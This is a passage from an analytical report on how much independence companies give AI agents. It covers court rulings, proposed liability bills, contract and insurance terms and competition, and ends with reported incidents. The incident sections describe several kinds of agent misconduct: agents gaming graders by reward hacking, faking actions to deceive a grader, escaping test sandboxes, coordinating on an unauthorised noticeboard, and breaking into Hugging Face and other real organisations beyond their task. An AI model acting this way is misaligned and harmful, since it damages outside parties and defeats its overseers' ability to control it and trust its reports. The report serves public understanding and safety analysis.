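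Where the software runs may matter more than how many decisions it makes. Amazon had argued that the assistant's actions belonged to Perplexity because Perplexity's servers directed it, but the court gave more weight to whose computer made the connection. The ruling gives less protection to developers whose agents work in a browser on the developers' own machines, even if those agents decide no more for themselves than Comet does. Greater independence could still matter in a later case, because the court stressed that the assistant "cannot operate wholly independently", as quoted in Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *9th Circuit reverses injunction* (2026).

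Amazon asked the Ninth Circuit to reconsider and lost again on 10 September (MediaPost, 2026, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*). The judges had noted that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service. On 21 September Amazon filed an amended complaint that relies on contract law, and it used the same terms of service to block Meta's AI assistant, Muse (Constantin, 2026, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*). On 1 December the district court cut back some of the new claims but let those about the iPhone and iPad versions proceed (Eslinger, 2026, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*).

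Congress could change the terms of this dispute. Senator Mark Warner's *AI AGENT Act*, introduced in July 2026, aims to give people and businesses a real choice of agents. It defines agents to include systems that follow "preestablished rules", so it might also cover the shop's fixed refund workflow.

### Hacking that nobody intended

Comet's users meant to visit Amazon, but the CFAA fits less well when an agent breaks into a computer that nobody told it to enter. According to a Taiwanese news report, *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), Georgetown University law professor Paul Ohm told a Senate hearing that existing law makes it hard to hold anyone responsible when no human intended the crime.

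Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy announced the AI Agent Accountability Act on 1 October 2026 to close this gap. It would amend the CFAA to make an agent's developers and operators (those who run it) civilly and criminally liable, and would let federal and state attorneys general sue to stop them. The bill had not passed by 9 November, when the law firm Dickinson Wright discussed it in *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026).

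Descriptions of the operator's offence differ significantly on who must be reckless and what the operator must know. MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking* describes operators who knowingly run an agent that "recklessly causes" damage. MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules* quotes Hawley as writing that users would be liable for deploying agents "in a reckless way". In the Taiwanese report, the operator must know that the agent will recklessly cause damage.

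Suppose the shop's refund agent breaks into a courier's database to trace a parcel. On the first description, the shop knew it was running the agent, so the case would depend on whether the agent was reckless. Recklessness normally means consciously ignoring a risk, which is awkward to prove about a program. On Hawley's description, a court would ask whether the shop itself ignored a risk, as courts already do with people. On the third description, convictions would be rare, because few shops would know about the break-in beforehand.

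Developers would face a standard closer to negligence. They would be liable if they failed to add reasonable safeguards when they knew, or had reason to know, that an agent could hack. Leading developers test their models for this ability, so most disputes would be about which safeguards are reasonable. That question is familiar in civil cases, but it is a more troubling basis for sending company heads to prison, as Murphy wants, because serious crimes usually require a guiltier state of mind than having had reason to know.

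Representative Lori Trahan released her CLAIM Act as draft legislation on 7 October. It would apply only to civil claims and would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, according to Wu (2026) in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*.

### Should an agent have a legal identity?

Legal scholars disagree about whether to adapt these rules or to direct some of them at the AI itself. Noam Kolt's *Governing AI Agents* uses agency law mainly to explain what goes wrong when one party acts for another. The agent knows things that the principal doesn't, has discretion, and may not be loyal. Principals usually respond with monitoring, rewards and penalties. Kolt doubts that these will work as well on software that acts very quickly and makes decisions nobody can interpret. An AI agent also has no salary to lose, so the threat of dismissal doesn't deter it as it would a purchasing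 manager.

In *The Law of AI Is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin propose judging the people and companies behind AI by objective standards, such as reasonable care or strict liability, which don't depend on the AI's state of mind. A company shouldn't owe a lower duty of care because it replaced an employee with a program. Their approach works well for compensation, where it would fill much of the gap that Ohm described. It is harder to extend to crimes that require intent, because it would punish careless people for offences that legislators meant for people who act deliberately.

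Daniel Gervais and John Nay are more open to treating AI as a legal subject. In *Artificial intelligence and interspecific law* (2023), they argue that legal systems may be readier for AI agents than many people believe, and that giving AI a legal form would define a target for legal action. Courts already attribute intent to companies, which have no minds of their own, but usually based on what employees knew and did. An agent working alone may have no employee behind its decision.

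Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) give the most detailed proposal, in *How to Count AIs*. They imagine an AI assistant that offers, unprompted, to speed up a user's home internet. The user taps "Yes", and the assistant starts seventeen copies of itself, consults other companies' models and ends up using a defence contractor's network without permission. When investigators arrive, some of the agents no longer exist, and nobody can tell which one approved the connection.

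Arbel and colleagues distinguish two kinds of identity that the law would need to establish. "Thin" identity links each action to a responsible human. "Thick" identity identifies the AI actor as a lasting unit with consistent goals, so that a penalty falls on the system that misbehaved. They consider thick identity necessary because agents increasingly make decisions that no person reviews, and penalties for humans can't prevent all the harm. Their argument requires AI to respond to incentives, but not to be conscious.

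The proposed "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, would provide both kinds of identity. People would own it and AI systems would run it. It could hold property, make contracts and be sued in its own name. Each official action would need a digital certificate, which an AI manager could share in limited form with other agents. Damages would reduce the money and computing power available for the managers' goals, so the managers would have a reason to obey the law and choose their subordinates carefully. A-corps whose managers chose badly would eventually run out of resources.

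Balkin rejected the premise of such schemes in 2015, when he wrote that the key question was how to divide rights and duties among human beings. After members of the European Parliament proposed "electronic persons", Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant warned in *Of, for, and by the people* (2017) that people could use artificial legal persons to shield themselves from liability. Arbel and colleagues partly answer this objection by requiring identifiable human owners, who could be responsible for harm they could reasonably have prevented.

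The certificate is most useful where the other party asks to see it, as a bank or a supplier would. An agent that guesses a network's password doesn't have to show a certificate, so the proposal helps less with the case that opens the paper. Arbel and colleagues don't expect enough companies to adopt A-corps voluntarily, and they discuss legal mandates. A mandate would still have to deal with thinly funded A-corps. One that held $10,000 could not pay for a $1 million loss, and its managers would have little to lose from any harm beyond the first $10,000.

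## How do liability, contracts, insurance and competition change the independence granted?

A company that can't pay for a loss has less reason to prevent it, whether people or AI systems run the company. Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, analysed this in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). His earlier paper, *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980), compared the two main rules for making companies pay. Shavell distinguishes care (the precautions somebody takes) from the level of activity (how much of the risky thing they do). For a deployer, approval prompts and spending caps are forms of care, and the number of jobs it gives an agent is its level of activity.

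### How much care, and how many jobs

Suppose an agent's action does an expected $5 of harm to outsiders without review and $1 with it, and a review costs $2. The review prevents $4 of harm for $2, so a court would call it reasonable care. But a reviewed action still costs $3, counting the review and the remaining harm, so it makes sense only if it brings in more than that.

Under negligence, a shop that reviews its agent's action has been careful and owes nothing for the $1 of harm that remains. It will therefore run the agent on a job that earns it $2.50, even though review and harm together cost $3 and the job leaves society 50 cents worse off. Under strict liability, the shop pays for any harm, however careful it was. It still reviews, because $2 for review and $1 for the remaining harm is less than $5 for the harm without review, but it now bears the full $3 and drops the job. Negligence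 therefore controls how carefully the shop uses its agent but not how often. This matters more for agents than for employees, because a deployer can start a thousand more copies of an agent in an afternoon.

Strict liability can also discourage useful work. If customers get most of the benefit from an agent but the shop pays for all the harm, the shop will use the agent too little. Customers who expect compensation may stop checking the delivery address.

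Liability also works poorly against companies with little money. Say a deployer has a 1% chance of causing a $1 million loss, and a $4,000 precaution would halve that chance. The precaution is worthwhile because it prevents $5,000 of expected harm. The table shows how much each company would save in expected damages by taking it.

| Company's assets | Saving under strict liability | Saving under negligence | Takes the precaution? |
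|---|---|---|---|
| $300,000 | $1,500 | $3,000 | Under neither rule |
| $500,000 | $2,500 | $5,000 | Only under negligence |
| $1 million | $5,000 | $10,000 | Under both |

Negligence works better than strict liability on the company with $500,000, because being careful frees it from all liability under negligence, while under strict liability it would still pay for half the accidents. Neither rule works on the poorest company. Strict liability therefore suits large developers better than small deployers, unless the law also requires small deployers to carry insurance.

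The review-cost formula of Darapaneni and colleagues gives a rough idea of how much independence depends on who pays. If the deployer bears only a share $s$ of the harm, the share of actions it leaves unreviewed becomes

$$a^* = \frac{c - s\,h}{2\,b\,s\,h}$$

In an illustration with assumed inputs ($b = 1.5$ and harm at 0.8 of the cost of a review), a deployer who bears all the harm leaves 8% of actions unreviewed. One who bears half of it leaves 50% unreviewed, and one who bears less than about 31% reviews nothing. If a review costs $2, the deployer who bears half the harm saves 21 cents per action by leaving 50% unreviewed instead of 8%, but this costs other people an extra 62 cents per action.

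The share $s$ depends both on the law and on whether victims can trace their losses to an agent. If half the victims never find out which agent caused their loss, the deployer pays for only half the harm, even if the law makes it liable for all of it. A deployer that keeps poor logs may therefore save money on both the logs and the claims that nobody can prove.

### Moving the loss by contract

Tort law determines whom a person harmed by an AI agent can sue, and contracts determine which of the companies behind the agent ultimately pays. Dickinson Wright reports that one of the biggest developers has updated its commercial terms to make business customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes.

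An older edition of OpenAI's *Business Terms* has similar wording. It makes customers solely responsible for how they use the model's output and for checking it, with human review "as appropriate". OpenAI supplies the service "as is" and limits its total liability to what the customer paid in the previous 12 months. If a shop pays $300 a month and its agent sends $40,000 of refunds to the wrong people, the shop could recover at most $3,600 unless it proved gross negligence or wilful misconduct. If an outsider sues OpenAI over the shop's application, the shop must cover the damages and legal fees, and the limit doesn't apply.

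OpenAI promises to defend customers against claims that its services infringe intellectual property, such as copyright. Anthropic has made a similar promise since January 2024, according to Mondaq's *Anthropic Joins the Party, Offers Copyright Shield to Enterprise AI Customers*. Neither promise covers a payment to the wrong person or a deleted database. Anthropic's also excludes claims that arise from combining its service with other companies' technology. Most useful agents involve such a combination, so even the copyright protection may cover less than a customer expects.

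Anthropic's commercial terms were still dated June 2025 in late October 2026, according to *Anthropic Commercial Terms*, a page on ConductAtlas, which uses software to track and summarise contracts. They also limit liability to 12 months' fees. ConductAtlas' *Limitation of Liability Cap* counts comparable limits on 285 of the 352 platforms it tracks, so they are ordinary in the software business and not specific to AI. But the software can now move money, and the limit is still tied to the fee, so the possible loss is much larger relative to the limit than it used to be.

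Companies that build products on these models pass the risk to their customers. PromptArmor's *Vendors are Deflecting Liability for Anything 'AI'* quotes several examples, though PromptArmor sells a service that tracks such clauses and benefits from alarming readers. Docker, whose software packages programs to run on any computer, disclaims liability for an agent's actions even if they were foreseeable. Its customers must also defend Docker against claims from third parties. Scoro's *AI Policy* makes clients who use its project-management software solely responsible for the decisions of any agent they create and for any outside agent they connect.

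Vercel's *Updates to Legal Terms* (2026) describes its changes as clarifying "shared responsibility" now that developers give AI tools access to their infrastructure. The new terms count connected tools as authorised users of Vercel's marketplace, so whatever the tools do there binds the customer.

Consumers get much the same treatment. On 30 September 2026 OpenAI added terms for users of its autonomous agents, called Dots. According to ConductAtlas, users must give clear instructions, set limits and monitor the agent, and they are liable for its transactions. Loyal Agents, a project advocating that AI companies accept duties of loyalty and care towards users, examined the terms of four consumer products and classified all four as implicitly leaving the risk with the user. Paying for a subscription made no real difference.

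Some of these terms are hard to reconcile with the product. In a passage quoted by ConductAtlas, Anthropic tells consumers not to rely on Claude's actions without independently confirming that they are accurate. A user can check a draft before using it, but checking a payment after the agent has sent it doesn't recover the money. Sanity's *AI Credits Terms of Service* (2026) charges for each agent action while describing AI as something to "assist, not replace, human judgment and oversight".

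It makes sense to hold the deployer liable, because it chooses the agent's tools and permissions. In theory, it wouldn't matter which company paid if deployers knew about the model's flaws. Suppose a flaw costs 10,000 deployers $500 each, or $5 million in total, and the developer can repair it for $1 million. Deployers who knew about the flaw would pay extra for the repair. But they can't inspect the model or see what it has done at other companies, so the developer may leave the flaw alone to save $1 million. If the developer were liable for everything, though, a shop using an agent would have little reason to cap the refunds it issues.

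The better division of liability makes each company pay for what it controls. Of the terms above, Splunk's come closest to this. According to PromptArmor, Splunk, which sells software for monitoring computer systems, remains liable for defects in its AI features and for its own gross negligence, while customers are liable for misuse, bad configuration and missing human review.

Contracts can also limit independence directly. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026), in force since 12 November, clarifies the rules for high-risk uses and adds controls for autonomous physical actions. Customers need qualified human oversight for decisions that affect health, finances or legal rights, according to Business Today's *Anthropic tightens Claude AI rules on model abuse, elections, weapons and surveillance*. Operators of dangerous equipment must be able to monitor and stop it, and the equipment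 must stay safe if Claude disconnects. According to ConductAtlas, Anthropic's commercial terms make customers cover claims from non-compliant use, so a customer that ignores these rules risks having to pay Anthropic's legal costs and damages. The oversight rule is hard to enforce because Anthropic often can't see whether a customer has anyone reviewing the work.

### What insurers will cover

A deployer left with the loss will usually try to insure it. Ordinary business policies cover injured customers and damaged property, and for years most didn't mention AI. But Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, issued optional clauses for use from January 2026 that exclude injury and damage arising from generative AI. In November 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked American regulators to let them exclude AI risks, including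 those from agents. AIG said it had no plans to use its exclusions yet.

Insurers worry more about many claims at once than about one big claim. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon said the industry could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, but not 10,000 losses at once from a developer's mistake.

Suppose 10,000 shops each have a 1% chance per year of a $10,000 loss. If the losses are independent, the insurer pays about $1 million every year, and a premium of $130 per shop will almost always cover the claims. If all the shops use the same model and one flaw would hit them all, the average is still $1 million a year, but the insurer pays nothing in most years and $100 million in a bad one. If it costs the insurer 5% a year to keep $100 million available, each shop must pay another $500 on top of its $100 of expected losses.

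Some specialist insurers do cover AI. In 2025 Armilla, a Canadian company, began offering a policy through Lloyd's of London that pays when an AI tool performs worse than it did in an initial assessment. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up founded to insure agents, wrote a standard for auditing agents before insuring them. These insurers could reward bounded use by charging less to insure a refund agent whose payments are capped, but they have very few past claims from which to calculate the discount.

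Insurance exclusions leave a rich deployer bearing more of the loss, so it should review more of the agent's actions. But a deployer with few assets may leave the agent as it is and go bankrupt after an accident, so the victim gets nothing. This is the usual argument for compulsory insurance.

Legal and technology experts discussed one version at a Congressional Internet Caucus panel in October 2026, as Keith reported in *Panel* (2026). This version would follow the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which governs American nuclear power. Under the Act, each operator must buy private insurance, now $500 million per site. If an accident costs more, every operator contributes up to about $160 million per reactor. The pool comes to roughly $16 billion, and the Act limits the industry's liability to that amount.

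For AI, such a pool would give developers a reason to watch one another, since each would help pay for the others' accidents. It would also guarantee some money for victims. But the experts noted that the technology changes quickly and that different companies' systems may share the same weaknesses, which both make the risk hard to price. The nuclear pool spreads its losses over more than ninety reactors, while only a handful of companies train the most capable models. The limit on liability is also a problem because it reduces the developer's share of the largest losses, where restraint matters most.

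### The person who takes the blame

An insurer or a court may ask whether a person approved the agent's action, and a contract may require that approval. This can reward a company for having an approver, even if that person reviews the actions poorly.

In a simple example, an AI agent's action causes $5 of harm if nobody reviews it. A careful review costs $2 and reduces the harm to $1. A clerk who clicks "approve" without reading costs ten cents and reduces the harm to $4.75. If a court accepts the click as reasonable care, the company pays only the ten cents and other people bear the $4.75 of harm. If the court requires the clerk to have had the time and information to judge the action, the click is no defence, and careful review becomes the company's cheapest choice.

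In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish describes how the nearest human operator takes the blame for a failure they could barely control, which protects the technology's reputation. The term comes from the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish's cases include the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the 2009 crash of an Air France airliner after its autopilot disconnected.

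Driving automation is a good test because companies have sold it for years with a human legally in charge. In 2018 one of Uber's experimental self-driving cars killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona. Prosecutors decided that Uber wasn't criminally liable and charged the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and got three years' probation. Uber had switched off the car's factory-fitted emergency braking while its own software drove, and had given Vasquez a job that people do badly, watching a machine that almost always works. But she was streaming a television show on her phone, so she wasn't blamed for something entirely outside her control.

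In 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Florida with Autopilot engaged when he dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car ran through a junction and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and badly injuring Dillon Angulo. Tesla had told drivers in its manual to stay attentive, and McGee had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the car's speed control. The plaintiffs argued that Tesla's marketing encouraged drivers to trust Autopilot too much and that Tesla should have stopped it from working on roads it wasn't designed for.

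In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami assigned 67% of the responsibility to McGee and 33% to Tesla. Tesla's share of the $129 million in compensation was about $43 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages. In February 2026 Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict or order a new trial. Tesla had said it would appeal.

A warning to the driver therefore didn't fully protect the manufacturer, at least before this jury. Tesla had won earlier trials over Autopilot in California, so one verdict doesn't settle what a manufacturer should expect. The plaintiffs' argument about unsuitable roads could apply to AI agents, since a developer can also decide where its product won't run.

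Software companies also advertise more than they accept responsibility for. Microsoft was selling its Copilot assistant to businesses while its terms of use described Copilot as being for "entertainment purposes only", according to TechBriefly's *Microsoft faces backlash over Copilot warning in its own terms* (2026). Microsoft called the phrase "legacy language" and promised to change it.

Mercedes-Benz chose the opposite arrangement with Drive Pilot, which it began selling in Germany in 2022. While the system was on and the driver used it properly, Mercedes accepted responsibility for how the car drove, and the driver could look away from the road. In return, the company restricted the system, at first to mapped motorways in good weather at up to 60 km/h. In January 2026 the German newspaper *Handelsblatt* reported that Mercedes was leaving Drive Pilot out of its revised S-Class because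 of low demand and high costs. The company turned to a system that can drive in many more places but needs the driver's supervision.

This fits Shavell's theory, because the company that took responsibility for harm allowed less independence. It also shows why few companies volunteer to take that responsibility. Customers seem to have preferred a system that did more and left them responsible, although Drive Pilot's price and low top speed may explain much of that. The comparison with office software is also imperfect, because a driver may have two seconds to correct the car, while a clerk with a refund on the screen can take two minutes if the employer allows it.

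### May a website refuse an agent?

An agent that shops or books travel needs access to websites. After the Ninth Circuit's ruling on Perplexity's browser, a website's terms of service became more important for keeping agents out.

According to PromptArmor, JPMorgan Chase's terms require agents to identify themselves, label all their traffic and answer truthfully if asked whether they are human. The customer is responsible for an agent even if it "exceeds the authority you gave it", and the bank can end its access at any time. PromptArmor objects that no language model will answer truthfully every time. The objection is fair, but ordinary code in the harness can label the traffic reliably, whatever the model writes.

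In *Delegation Rights*, Zhang and Xu (2026) ask who should decide whether a user's agent may operate the user's account. They consider a narrow right, which the user could revoke at any time and which would let the agent do only what the user could already do by hand. Their model includes the user, the company that provides the agent, and the platform, such as a shop or social network. Each invests before they bargain over the gains. For example, the user might set up a workflow, and the agent provider might adapt its software to the platform.

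The platform's veto discourages those investments. Suppose, in a simplified example with invented numbers, that the three parties together gain 90 from letting the agent work, but the agent provider must first spend 32 on adapting its software. The model divides the gains by Shapley value, which gives each party its average contribution over all the orders in which the three could join. If the platform can refuse the agent, there is no gain unless all three take part, so each gets 30. The provider would lose 2, so it doesn't adapt the software.

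If the user has a right to use an agent, the user and the provider might gain 60 without the platform's cooperation. The platform adds only the remaining 30, and only when it joins last, which happens in a third of the possible orders. Its share therefore falls to 10, the other two get 40 each, and the provider earns 8.

The user's right creates a different problem, because the agent may also slow down the site or expose other customers' data. Suppose this does 20 of harm to other people and the provider could prevent it by spending 5. The provider doesn't bear the harm, so it doesn't spend the 5. Zhang and Xu therefore propose certified delegation. A platform would not be allowed to refuse an agent that meets verifiable standards for security, user authorisation and record-keeping, but could refuse any other. In the example, the provider would spend the 5 to meet the standards and still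 earn 3.

The model supports the case for conditional access, but not for any particular set of conditions. Zhang and Xu describe their simulations as illustrations rather than estimates of a real dispute. They find that the best rule varies, with platform control more attractive where privacy or system security matters most. Their proposal also depends on a certifier that can judge software whose behaviour varies from run to run. Chase already has conditions much like theirs, but it keeps the right to refuse an agent that meets them all, a right it would lose under their scheme.

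### Restraint among competitors

Competition makes restraint expensive for a company that acts alone, which is why Gwern expected human approval to disappear. Suppose releasing a new model now would cause an expected $90 million of harm to other people, and delaying it would prevent that harm. The delay costs the developer $80 million if its rivals go ahead and $10 million if they wait too. A developer liable for all the harm delays whatever its rivals do. A developer liable for half expects to pay $45 million, so it delays only if its rivals do. A developer liable for none of it never delays. Liability and agreements between competitors can therefore partly substitute for each other.

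Anthropic moved towards the conditional position in February 2026. Its Responsible Scaling Policy had committed it to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (Semafor, February 2026) reports that the revised policy dropped that pledge and that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. One would expect this from a company that bears all the losses from its own pause and gets only part of the benefit. The change also left the public with fewer commitments to hold the company to.

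Anthropic still made limited pauses after its own models had broken into other organisations' systems. It halted outside cybersecurity tests and suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks that summer, as it explained in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026).

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the company paused one kind of training for two weeks in August and held back its largest planned run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (September 2026). On 20 September, an agent in training got around a network filter and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI then paused all other training, testing and use of its most capable models with tools, the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (September 2026).

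A few days later, Reuters relayed a *Wall Street Journal* report that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, September 2026). In internal tests, the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope. This defect bears directly on independence because permissions written as instructions are of little use if the model ignores them, whereas a deployer can compensate for frequent errors by checking the model's work.

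OpenAI's competitors did not wait for it to resume training. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 two days after the incident of 20 September, and Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September, initially with restricted access. OpenAI said it would resume training once it was confident in additional safeguards. It could still sell its earlier model, GPT-6 Astra, so the pause cost it less than it would have cost a company with nothing else to sell.

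Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology, a non-profit, sued OpenAI under California's computer-crime and unfair-competition laws. In its defence, OpenAI has pointed to its slower development and the model it held back, Dickinson Wright reports. Florida's attorney general has also sued the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman. He wants a court to bar OpenAI from developing new models without safeguards that a third party has approved. If courts give credit for pauses, companies will have a financial reason to make them. Outsiders cannot tell whether that reason influenced OpenAI in September, because a serious accident also threatens its reputation, security and relations with the government.

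### Has liability changed how anyone builds agents?

No published study appears to have measured how liability, contracts, insurance or competition change the independence that companies grant agents. The contracts show that companies try to avoid paying for agents' mistakes, but not that companies give agents more independence once they have avoided that liability. The teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed mostly said they limited their agents because the agents were unreliable. Unreliable agents also cause the losses that companies fear being liable for, but a team might keep the same limits even if nobody could sue it.

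The nearest good evidence comes from medicine. Michael Frakes and Jonathan Gruber, in *Defensive Medicine* (2019), studied American military hospitals, where active-duty patients could not sue for malpractice but other patients could. Immunity from lawsuits reduced spending on inpatient care by about 5%, with no measurable harm to patients. Liability thus changed doctors' behavior modestly, and the extra care it prompted seems to have achieved little. Approval prompts for AI agents could also achieve little if companies add them mainly as a legal defense.

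California's ban on blaming an autonomous AI and Europe's new product liability rules allow a better test. Researchers could record which actions the same agent takes without approval in different places, before and after each change. They would need logs from deployers, who may hesitate to share records that a plaintiff could later request.

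## What harm has come from giving agents independence?

Deployers rarely publish logs of what their agents do, so the best records of harm come from AI developers and a government institute that investigated accidents in their own tests. The most detailed record is OpenAI's August 2026 technical report on how its agents broke into Hugging Face. It also describes smaller events from the agents' training, which help explain how an agent pursuing a goal can do something nobody asked for.

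### From a goal to an unwanted action

In one example of what researchers call reward hacking, a training task required an agent to recreate a software library without seeing the original. The agent could send inputs to a hidden copy and compare the outputs with its own. It found a way to access the hidden copy and pasted it into its answer, and the training system rewarded it for doing so.

A simple comparison explains why training can encourage it. Suppose a task pays 1 for a pass and nothing for a fail. Honest work passes with probability $p$, a forbidden shortcut works with probability $q$, and the grader catches a share $d$ of the shortcuts. Training then favours the shortcut whenever

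$$q(1-d) > p$$

If nobody can solve the task honestly, $p$ is zero, and any shortcut that sometimes escapes detection earns more than an honest attempt. At the scale of its training, OpenAI unintentionally set some impossible tasks, which had missing files or broken tools. When it reviewed one of the training runs behind the model that led the Hugging Face attack, it found that agents had probed the systems around them more often as training went on.

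Agents also tend to treat obstacles as problems to solve. In May 2026 OpenAI gave an agent a spreadsheet task that required online files, but the agent had no internet access. A person would probably have reported that the links didn't open. The agent kept working for a long time and tried unsuccessfully to break through the software separating it from the internet. Another agent had to make a post on a practice social media site show a particular time, but the site had no setting for that. The agent discovered that its browser had full control of the machine and used this to change the time.

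Developers can't simply train this persistence away, because agents need it for long tasks. Recovering from a failed test and getting around a permission barrier both involve looking for another route after one has failed. OpenAI concedes that a hidden shortcut is sometimes what the user wants, which makes it hard to separate acceptable workarounds from unacceptable ones in training.

The damage an agent can do depends on what it can reach. OpenAI's test sandboxes had no direct internet connection, but the agents needed to install software, so they shared a login to an internal package store that could fetch files from outside. Agents could also see what other agents had left in the store. Permission to install software therefore also let them pass messages to each other and, once they had found flaws in the store, get out of the sandboxes.

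The agents posted more than one person could have reviewed at the time. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counts more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. A reviewer who spent 30 seconds on each would need about 580 hours, or more than 14 working weeks.

### The breach of Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a site where developers share AI models and datasets. The agents that attacked it were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can exploit a given software flaw to retrieve a secret string. Their instructions allowed them to exploit only that flaw. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block hacking because it wanted to measure the models' full ability. Some agents had budgets large enough to run for days. METR estimates that about 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that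 OpenAI had trained for persistence and teamwork. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also sells to the public with more safeguards.

Many of the tasks had no legitimate solution. OpenAI found 198 tasks, 22% of the 898 in the test, that no model had ever answered correctly. These made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their noticeboard, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. The test's creators say 30% to 40% of the tasks are impossible. If they are right, models must have solved some of the impossible tasks by means the test didn't allow.

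Within hours of setting up their noticeboard on 8 July, the agents had worked out how to generate the correct flag for any task, so they didn't need to attack Hugging Face to pass. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and concluded that a grader would also check their transcripts for cheating. Although OpenAI had no such check, hundreds of agents spent days trying to work out how the grader operated and how to fool it. According to METR, they attacked Hugging Face mainly to look for clues about the grader. OpenAI says they were looking for solutions, but METR's account fits better with the agents already being able to generate the flags.

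On 10 July an agent found working login details that Hugging Face users had accidentally exposed, and shared them. The next day it found a way to get private data from Hugging Face's servers, and hundreds of agents dropped their other projects to join in. METR found that more than 90% of the 533 agents that had been on the noticeboard for at least four hours when the attack began took part. In all, about 700 agents participated, out of roughly 1,200 that used the board and tens of thousands that OpenAI had launched.

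METR had the agents' written reasoning, in which they recognised that the attack was outside their task and unethical. They joined because they expected the group's research to be useful and were generally inclined to help other agents. Their reasoning contradicts Fortune (2026), which reported a month before the two investigations came out that the AI didn't know it was hacking. Fortune quoted Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face, who said the agent "wasn't trying to break things", and he may be right about the aim.

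The agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, copied four private code repositories, and took internal passwords and some users' private data. They went from controlling one server process to having administrator-level access in several parts of the system in under 13 hours. They also proposed a change to the company's private source code, but it never took effect.

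Hugging Face discovered the intrusion, cut off access on 13 July and announced it three days later. OpenAI connected the attack to its own agents only on 20 July, after an alert about its internal systems. It had missed several earlier chances, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) points out. In late May one of its teams saw agents using an unauthorised noticeboard and reaching the internet. On 27 June staff on duty traced a monitoring tool's alarm to ExploitGym but advised that the test could continue. On 5 July staff found that agents had taken administrator control of the package store. They repaired the flaw and restarted testing on 7 July, and within a day agents had built a new noticeboard.

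People reviewed what was happening more than once and let it continue. Leaders of the response didn't know about the noticeboard or what it meant, although another team had seen one in May. Unlike the tired clerk who approves refunds without reading them, the staff investigated, but each group had only some of the information.

METR's account also has limits. Its three investigators had six days at OpenAI and about 1,300 transcripts, most extremely long, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read them. That model had taken part in the attack, and METR couldn't rule out that its summaries were too favorable to the agents. OpenAI could also remove confidential details before publication, though METR says it marked any removal that mattered to its conclusions. About 7% of the transcripts contained actions that agents had faked, apparently as small tests of a way to deceive the grader, and a log is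 weaker evidence if the agent can alter it.

Unconfirmed claims also link OpenAI's agents to RubyGems, the public library of software packages for the Ruby language. OpenAI's report mentions a Ruby package, but the agents used it against OpenAI's own package store.

### Break-ins during other tests

OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to review 141,006 test runs in which Claude might have reached the internet. It found six in which Claude had broken into a total of three real organisations. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes them. In each case, the task was to find a flag hidden on a fictional company's network, and the prompt told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access. Claude did have internet access, because Anthropic and Irregular, which supplied the test environment, had misunderstood each other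 about the set-up.

| Model | What it attacked | Damage | What it did when the target looked real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | A real company with the same name as the fictional one | Took passwords and reached a database with several hundred rows of customer or business data | Carried on |
| Claude Mythos 5 (one run) | Anyone who installed a malicious package that it had published | The package ran on 15 systems, and Claude used a security company's stolen passwords to get further in | Reasoned that it was still in a simulation |
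| Internal research model (one run) | An unrelated company, after scanning about 9,000 targets | Broke into a web application | Stopped |

The earliest of these break-ins dates from April, and Anthropic found them in late July. By the time it published, it had contacted two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed the break-ins.

Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' training, because a model that believes it is in a simulation has no reason to spare the targets. This is a good defence of the internal model but a weaker one of the other two. Opus 4.7 recognised in all four runs that the company was real. Mythos 5 noted early on that publishing the package would be wrong on the real internet. To publish it, the model had to open an email account, and it tried to get money for a phone number. Anthropic acknowledges that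 this fell short of ideal behaviour.

Less is known about a break-in at a website of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. In September 2026 Prime Minister Anthony Albanese confirmed that an OpenAI agent had entered Medicare's statistics portal and opened both public and non-public files, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). The case appears in the article among incidents that occurred during testing. The article doesn't include the agent's task, the contents of the non-public files or who noticed the break-in. A statistics portal may not hold patients' records, so the confirmation alone doesn't establish that anyone's medical details leaked.

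### A customer's deleted database

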